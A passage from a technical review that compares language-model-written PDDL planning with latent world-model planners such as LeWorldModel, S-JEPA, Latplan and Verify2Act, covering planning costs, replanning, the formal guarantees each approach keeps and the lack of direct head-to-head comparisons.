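If a model writes 33,000 tokens at 100 per second, the files take 330 seconds. If the domain file is then reused for 1,000 problems, that time averages 0.33 seconds per problem. Each problem still needs its own problem file. The file for the two-room task has about 100 tokens, which a model could write in a second if it didn't reason first. With GPT-5.5, the whole process took Rosa and colleagues about 15 seconds for depots, logistics and satellites, so with a reused domain file, writing the problem file would account for nearly all the time.

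Direct planning has no such saving, because the model reasons through every problem from the start. At 74 seconds per problem, it takes longer in total than a reused domain file from the sixth problem on:

330 + 15 × 6 = 420 seconds, against 74 × 6 = 444 seconds

The comparison is rough because the 74 seconds come from DeepSeek and the 15 from GPT-5.5. The gain is larger if ordinary software can supply the initial state, as a video game did in the tests by Balyo and colleagues, because the language model then translates only the goal.

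The calculation assumes that the domain file works for all 1,000 problems. If one problem in a hundred exposed an error that took another 330 seconds to repair, the average time per problem would rise by 3.3 seconds. Some errors, such as the missing gripper condition, would go unnoticed and add no planning time.

A latent planner must also be trained once. LeWorldModel trains in a few hours; if that means three, training adds about 11 seconds per problem over 1,000 problems. This excludes the time to collect the training recordings, which for Push-T are 20,000 expert demonstrations. Each new goal also needs a full search, and replanning adds more search time.

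### What one latent plan costs

With *R* = 30, *N* = 300 and *H* = 5, LeWorldModel makes 45,000 predictions per plan on Push-T. It makes a third as many on the other tasks. Maes and colleagues report that planning takes less than one second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, but they don't say which GPU they timed it on.

LeWorldModel is faster mainly because it encodes each image as one vector, while DINO-WM uses about 200. The speed difference matters when planning time is short. With a full search, DINO-WM did better than LeWorldModel on Cube, but when both were limited to the same number of arithmetic operations, LeWorldModel did much better on Cube and Push-T.

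Feng and colleagues timed LeWorldModel on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. With ten prediction steps per candidate instead of five, a plan took 1.24 seconds, excluding image encoding. The planner made 90,000 predictions in that time, averaging about 14 microseconds each, because the GPU evaluates all 300 candidates at once. The 30 rounds must run in sequence, as must the ten steps within each round, because each step starts from the previous prediction. The GPU therefore makes 300 passes one after another, at about 4 milliseconds each. Adding candidates takes little extra time until the GPU is fully occupied, but doubling the rounds or the steps roughly doubles the time.

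Larger models are much slower. Assran and colleagues timed V-JEPA 2-AC on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with 800 candidates, ten rounds and one prediction step. It took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that predicts outcomes by generating video, took four minutes per action on the same card with only 80 candidates. Each prediction took 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 with Cosmos, which is 150 times as long. Even at 16 seconds per action, planning a task of 20 actions would take more than five minutes.

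### Replanning and shorter searches

Replanning multiplies the planning time. In one test by Feng and colleagues, the planner replanned after every five movements of a 50-movement task, each time planning to the end of the task. It therefore made ten plans, with ten prediction steps per candidate in the first, nine in the second and so on down to one in the last. For these 55 steps, a model that predicts one step at a time would make 55 × 30 = 1,650 passes. At LeWorldModel's speed on the A100, these would take 6.8 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a single plan.

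Their own predictor returns all ten future states in one pass. It cut the time for a ten-step plan to 0.37 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds per round, so the ten plans would take at most 3.7 seconds. Frequent replanning raised its success on Push-T from 39% to 56% but made no difference on Two-Room. Plans of more than ten steps take longer because they need a second pass.

*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) scores a candidate without predicting the intermediate states. Its model, S-JEPA, learns to recover the latent state of a future image from a noisy copy, given the current image and the actions in between. To plan, the method adds noise to the latent state of the goal and has the model remove the noise as if the robot had taken the candidate's actions. A small error means those actions probably lead to the goal. Each candidate needs one pass for each noise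 level the planner checks, however many actions it contains, so *H* drops out of the formula.

The table gives planning times per problem on an RTX 3090, an older consumer GPU, averaged over 50 problems per task with three rounds of replanning.

| Task | DINO-WM | S-JEPA | Solved by DINO-WM | Solved by S-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 174 s | 11 s | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | 554 s | 60 s | 92% | 90% |
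| Wall | 73 s | 18 s | 92% | 90% |

A simpler predictor also jumped straight to the final state but used the ordinary latent distance. It was as fast but solved only 61% on Push-T and 70% on Wall. The single pass made planning faster, and the new score kept the success rate from falling. Hu and colleagues also applied their score to an existing navigation model without retraining it. On the same card, planning a route took 4.5 seconds instead of 188, with almost the same error.

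The new score doesn't always save time. In a simulated tabletop environment, S-JEPA took 3.1 seconds per plan on the RTX 3090, while a model built like V-JEPA 2-AC took 1.5 seconds. Both predicted the final state directly, but S-JEPA checked two noise levels. The robot carried out two steps of each plan, or 0.2 seconds of movement, before planning again. A simulator can be paused during planning, but objects on a real table may keep moving. On a real arm, with an RTX 4090, each plan took 1.2 seconds.

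A symbolic plan can cover hundreds of actions, and the robot needs a new one only when something goes wrong. But the PDDL planning times don't include computing the movements for each action.

### When the time runs out

How long a classical search takes is hard to predict from the size of the PDDL files. When Murray and colleagues used Fast Downward to find optimal plans, it solved all the packing and hiking tasks but none of the trading, newspaper or research tasks within 30 minutes. If the planner hits its limit before finding a plan, PDDLCoder reports to the language model only that the search ran out of time or memory, without the details it gives when a task is unsolvable. This report doesn't show whether the files are wrong or just hard to search, so the model may change correct files.

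A latent planner runs a fixed number of rounds and then returns the best action sequence it found, or the average of the best ones. Maes and colleagues found that planning time stayed the same across tasks when the settings were unchanged. This helps a robot that must act at regular intervals, but planning time does not indicate the quality of the plan. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the shortest searches always returned a plan, but none of the plans worked.

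A classical planner can keep the best plan it has found while it looks for a better one, so a longer search never leaves it with a worse plan. With a latent planner, however, a longer search can make the real outcome worse, as it did for DINO-WM on Wall.

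## Can the two be combined, and has either beaten the other on the same task?

Several systems combine symbols with learned latent states. They differ in where the rules come from and which part does the search, and these two choices determine whether any of the guarantees of classical planning still hold.

### Latplan: learning PDDL from pairs of images

Latplan learns a planning model from images and gives it to an ordinary classical planner. Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced the system in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, and Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) described its most developed version in a journal paper of the same title. Latplan trains on pairs of images that show a scene before and after one move, without anyone naming the facts or labeling the moves.

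1. An encoder turns each image into a row of up to 300 bits. A decoder must redraw the image from the bits, which forces them to keep what the image shows.
2. Another network compares the bits before and after a move and assigns the move to one of up to 6,000 unnamed actions.
3. Two further networks learn which bits each action changes and which bits it requires. Their design allows only the kinds of preconditions and effects that PDDL can express, so a program can write them out as a domain file.
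4. To plan, Latplan encodes an image of the current scene and an image of the goal into a problem file, and Fast Downward searches for a plan.
5. A validator such as VAL works out the bits after each step, and the decoder draws them as images so that a person can follow the plan.

Suppose a photograph of the two-room task gives the bits 1010 while the door is closed and 1001 once it is open. The simplest version of Latplan would write this move as

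```
(:action a1
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (z0) (not (z1)) (z2) (not (z3)))
  :effect (and (not (z2)) (z3)))
```

This version writes one action for each move it has seen, so its planner can find a plan only if the training images cover every step of that plan. The 2021 version generalises to moves it has not seen. On a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, it learned from 5,000 of the 967,680 possible moves.

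Fast Downward's guarantees hold for the generated files as they do for any other PDDL. Asai and colleagues tested whether the plans were also valid in the actual puzzles. They gave Latplan 40 problems of each kind and wrote a program for each puzzle that checked the decoded images for illegal moves.

| Puzzle | Plans found | Plans that work in the puzzle | Plans that are also shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
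| Eight sliding tiles, usual goal | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| Eight sliding tiles, random goal | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Fifteen sliding tiles, cut from a photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| LightsOut (switching off a grid of lights) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut, distorted image | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Stacking blocks | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| Total | 270 | 256 | 167 |

All 270 plans were valid in the learned PDDL, but 14 broke the rules of the puzzle. In the first row, A* always returned a shortest plan for the learned PDDL, but only six were shortest in the puzzle. One unnecessary precondition in a learned action can force a detour. The results also depend on the training settings. Asai and colleagues tried 30 settings per puzzle and reported the one with the most working plans. A user couldn't identify that setting without a program to check the plans. When they chose the settings by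 the number of shortest plans instead, every working plan in the first row was shortest.

Completeness can fail because camera noise can flip a bit that the decoder ignores, giving two photographs of the same scene different bits. Suppose a fifth bit flips and the goal photograph encodes as 10011, while every plan ends in 10010. The planner would explore every state and correctly report that the file contains no plan, although the robot could reach the scene in the photograph. Asai and colleagues reduced this problem by removing randomness from the encoder after training and by training it to leave a bit false unless the image gives evidence for it. Fewer searches then ended without a plan, but adding noise to the test images still reduced the number of working plans from 256 to 238.

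Errors like these are hard to repair because nobody can read the file. The Sokoban file has 47,495 actions, and its predicates have names like `z17`. Latplan also needs retraining when a new object appears, and its training moves must be sampled evenly from the whole environment, which is difficult on a real robot.

### Written rules and learned perception

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026), people write the rules, and a neural network learns only to recognise the facts. In the main test, an agent on a grid must step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the next room. The network gives each cell six numbers between 0 and 1, one each for agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door.

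For each recorded run, the encoder's only labels are whether the agent reached the goal, whether it touched lava and whether the door opened. What each cell contains has to be inferred from the rules. For example, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, and the next cell isn't the door, that cell must be a wall. Training adjusts the encoder until its readings fit the rules and the labels. With 200 recorded runs, it recognised every concept without error. Another method given the same rules and labels scored an average F1 of 0.78 even with 3,200 runs.

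During planning, the encoder processes the first image, and the rules compute every later state. The search starts from 128 random plans and adjusts their actions by gradient ascent to make the statement "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible. This requires a logic in which statements can be partly true. In the version that planned best, the truth value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B, that of "A or B" is the larger, and that of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A.

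This logic preserves soundness relative to the rules. The smaller of two numbers is above ½ exactly when both are, the larger is above ½ exactly when at least one is, and 1 − *x* is above ½ exactly when *x* is below it. So as long as no value is exactly ½, rounding the values to true or false at the start gives the same answer as rounding at the end. A plan whose goal statement scores above ½ is therefore valid under the rules, and it works in the world if the rules are right and the encoder's output for the first image is correct.

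The other logic that Andreoni and colleagues tried doesn't have this property. It gives "A or B" the value *a* + *b* − *ab*, so three statements with a value of 0.3 each combine to 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. "At least one of these is true" then counts as true, although each statement is closer to false than to true. In rooms with three times the usual amount of lava, planning with this logic solved 68.6% of problems, compared with 88.4% with the first logic.

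The combination loses completeness, because gradient ascent can miss a plan and can't show that none exists. Every test problem had a solution, but the planner solved only 96.3% of those with a normal amount of lava. A classical planner could search the same rules exhaustively. Andreoni and colleagues chose gradient ascent because they want to add continuous quantities later.

They compared their method with an adapted LeWorldModel on the same 100 problems for each of ten training runs.

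| Task | Written rules | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with an open passage | 100% | nearly all |
| Two rooms with a button and a door | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two rooms with lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Sliding on ice between rocks, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Sliding on ice, no more moves than the shortest plan needs | 100% | 3.6% |

LeWorldModel had easier conditions in several ways. It received a reward signal for every image, trained for about four times as many steps, and planned again from a new image every five actions, while the other method planned once. But it had to learn how the environment works, whereas the other method had the complete, correct rules. In the third row, Andreoni and colleagues replaced the other method's rule for the door. LeWorldModel's 7.2% is unsurprising because it had no such rule to replace and had never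 seen a door like that.

The gap comes mostly from LeWorldModel's predictions, which add error over many steps, while applying a correct rule repeatedly adds none. A probe could read the concepts from the model's encodings of real images without error, but after 40 predicted steps the probe's F1 score for the agent and the door fell to 0.86, or to 0.57 when the model had trained on only 50 runs.

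The experiment therefore measures the benefit of complete and correct rules, but rules written by a language model may be incomplete or wrong. Perception was also unusually easy, because the encoder could examine each 8 × 8 pixel cell separately.

### Verify2Act: a language model proposes and a latent model checks

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) uses a latent world model to check plans. The vision-language model GPT-4o proposes three plans from the camera image, each made of steps such as "put the red block on the blue block". The world model predicts the scene after each step, and two learned scores rate each plan. The first estimates the probability that the predicted final scene satisfies the instruction, and the second measures whether consecutive predicted scenes are consistent with each other. If no plan passes, GPT-4o proposes new ones, up to two more times.

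Eze and Crick tried this on a small robot arm, with ten trials of each of six block-moving tasks. Every method used GPT-4o and the same motor skills.

| Method | Successful trials (of 60) | Plans that were correct | Individual steps carried out successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a check | 32 | 93.3% | 69.2% |
| Check by an image-generating model | 28 | 93.3% | 61.5% |
| Check by an earlier latent model, RLA-WM | 37 | 95.0% | 73.0% |
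| Verify2Act | 50 | 100% | 82.5% |

Verify2Act succeeded in 18 more trials than GPT-4o alone, but GPT-4o alone chose a wrong plan in only four trials, so catching wrong plans can account for at most four of the extra successes. The rest came from the arm dropping or misplacing fewer blocks, although both systems used the same motor skills. Verify2Act's check may favour plans that are easier to carry out, or the trials may have differed for reasons unrelated to the check.

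"Verified" here means that a weighted average of the two scores reached 0.5, each predicted step looked consistent, and the model's uncertainty stayed below a limit. With equal weights, a plan with a 20% estimated chance of reaching the goal and a consistency score of 0.9 would get 0.55 and pass. If no plan has passed after the last attempt, the robot carries out the best unverified one.

The RLA-WM trials are the clearest evidence that this kind of verification can fail to pick out the plans that work. The check accepted 62% of the plans that the robot carried out. Those plans succeeded 59% of the time, while the plans it had never accepted succeeded 67% of the time. In a simulated nut-assembly test, 61.8% of the plans that Verify2Act's own check accepted succeeded.

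The scores are still informative. Eze and Crick simulated every possible plan for 42 real scenes to find the correct ones, then had the model rank all the plans. The model put a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes when given the camera image and in 97.6% when given a clean computer rendering of the scene, compared with about 6% for guessing. On nut assembly, adding the check raised success from 17% to 58%.

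Verify2Act achieves a higher success rate on tasks similar to its training data, but it provides none of the classical guarantees. Unlike VAL, it has no written rules to check a plan against, and it can't show that a task is impossible by considering only three candidates.

### A JEPA with a fixed list of skills

Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, calls a related design a neuro-symbolic JEPA predictor. One network picks a skill from a fixed list, a JEPA predictor forecasts the latent state that should follow, and a third network generates the movements. The system doesn't search over plans. Its symbolic part is the list of skills and a rule for moving to the next intermediate goal when the current latent state comes within a distance *τ* of it.

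Lee shows when this rule would limit errors. If two scenes whose objects are *d* centimetres apart always have latent states at least *μd* apart, then a latent distance below *τ* means a physical distance below *τ*/*μ*. With *τ* = 1 and *μ* = 0.5, the robot would be within 2 cm of the milestone. But if the encoder gives the same latent state to an open and a closed door, *μ* is zero and the bound disappears. No network design can enforce *μ*, so Lee presents the bound as an expectation to test, but didn't measure *μ*. The experiments used one goal image per task, so the robot never had to move from one milestone to another.

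On LIBERO-10, the simulated household tasks also called LIBERO-Long, the system succeeded in 40.0% of 200 attempts with two cameras and 10.5% with one. These figures come from a single training run for each set-up and are below earlier results on the same tasks, as Lee acknowledges. The fixed list also limits what the robot can do, and the skills have no written preconditions that a planner could use to order them.

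*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the latent state more structure without adding symbols. It describes a scene by a few "slots", which often correspond to objects, and by maps of where each slot appears. This improved planning on ten simulated tasks, but the slots come without rules that a classical planner could use to search.

### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have run PDDL written by a language model and a latent planner on the same tasks with the same inputs. One reason is that researchers test the two approaches on different problems. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers test JEPA planners mostly on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze. *TESS* (2026), which describes a household task planner, finds that most work combining language models with classical planners uses small classical problems, such as those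 from planning competitions. The original LeWorldModel paper by Maes and colleagues used five baselines, all learned. Matched comparisons are new even among learned models. *LaLa-World* (2026) compares planning with two models trained on the same data, one latent and one image-generating, and presents this as the first such test.

The nearest comparisons each lack one of the two approaches.

| Study | Symbols or language | Latent planner | Success rates | What is missing |
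|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues, two rooms with a button and a door | complete rules written by people | LeWorldModel | 100% and 37.8% | a language model, and equal information |
| Eze and Crick, five instructions in a row | GPT-4o planning directly | DINO-WM | 70% and 66% | PDDL |
| Eze and Crick, nut assembly | GPT-4o planning directly | DINO-WM | 17% and 20% | PDDL |

In Eze and Crick's two tests, the language model and the latent planner performed about equally well, differing by a few attempts, and neither came close to the best method on nut assembly. PDDL did better than direct planning in Kamale and Berenson's tests and in PSALM-V's household tasks. Taken together, these results do not show that PDDL beats latent planning, because the tasks, the models and the robots' skills all differed.

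Results on the same benchmark aren't always directly comparable either. On LIBERO's long tasks, Lee's system scored 40.0% and the system from He and colleagues scored 50.7%, but the second had practised in the simulator, while Lee's had learned only from the supplied demonstrations.

A fair test would need a definition of equal input, because a PDDL pipeline starts from a description and a set of motor skills, while a latent planner starts from recordings and a goal image. In the two-room task, either the description or the recordings may leave out the gripper condition. An experimenter could give both systems the same description, recordings and skills, then test them on problems where the missing condition matters and on problems with no solution.

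The choice of tasks could also decide the winner in advance. Push-T favours latent world models because success depends on exactly how the block slides and turns, which is hard to express as PDDL facts. A PDDL file could contain an action such as "push the block to the target", but the motor skill behind it would have to solve the whole problem. Tasks with doors, drawers and a required order favour PDDL, especially if reliable skills for each step already exist. A more informative experiment would vary the number of ordered steps and the precision of the movements separately, and report where each approach starts to fail.
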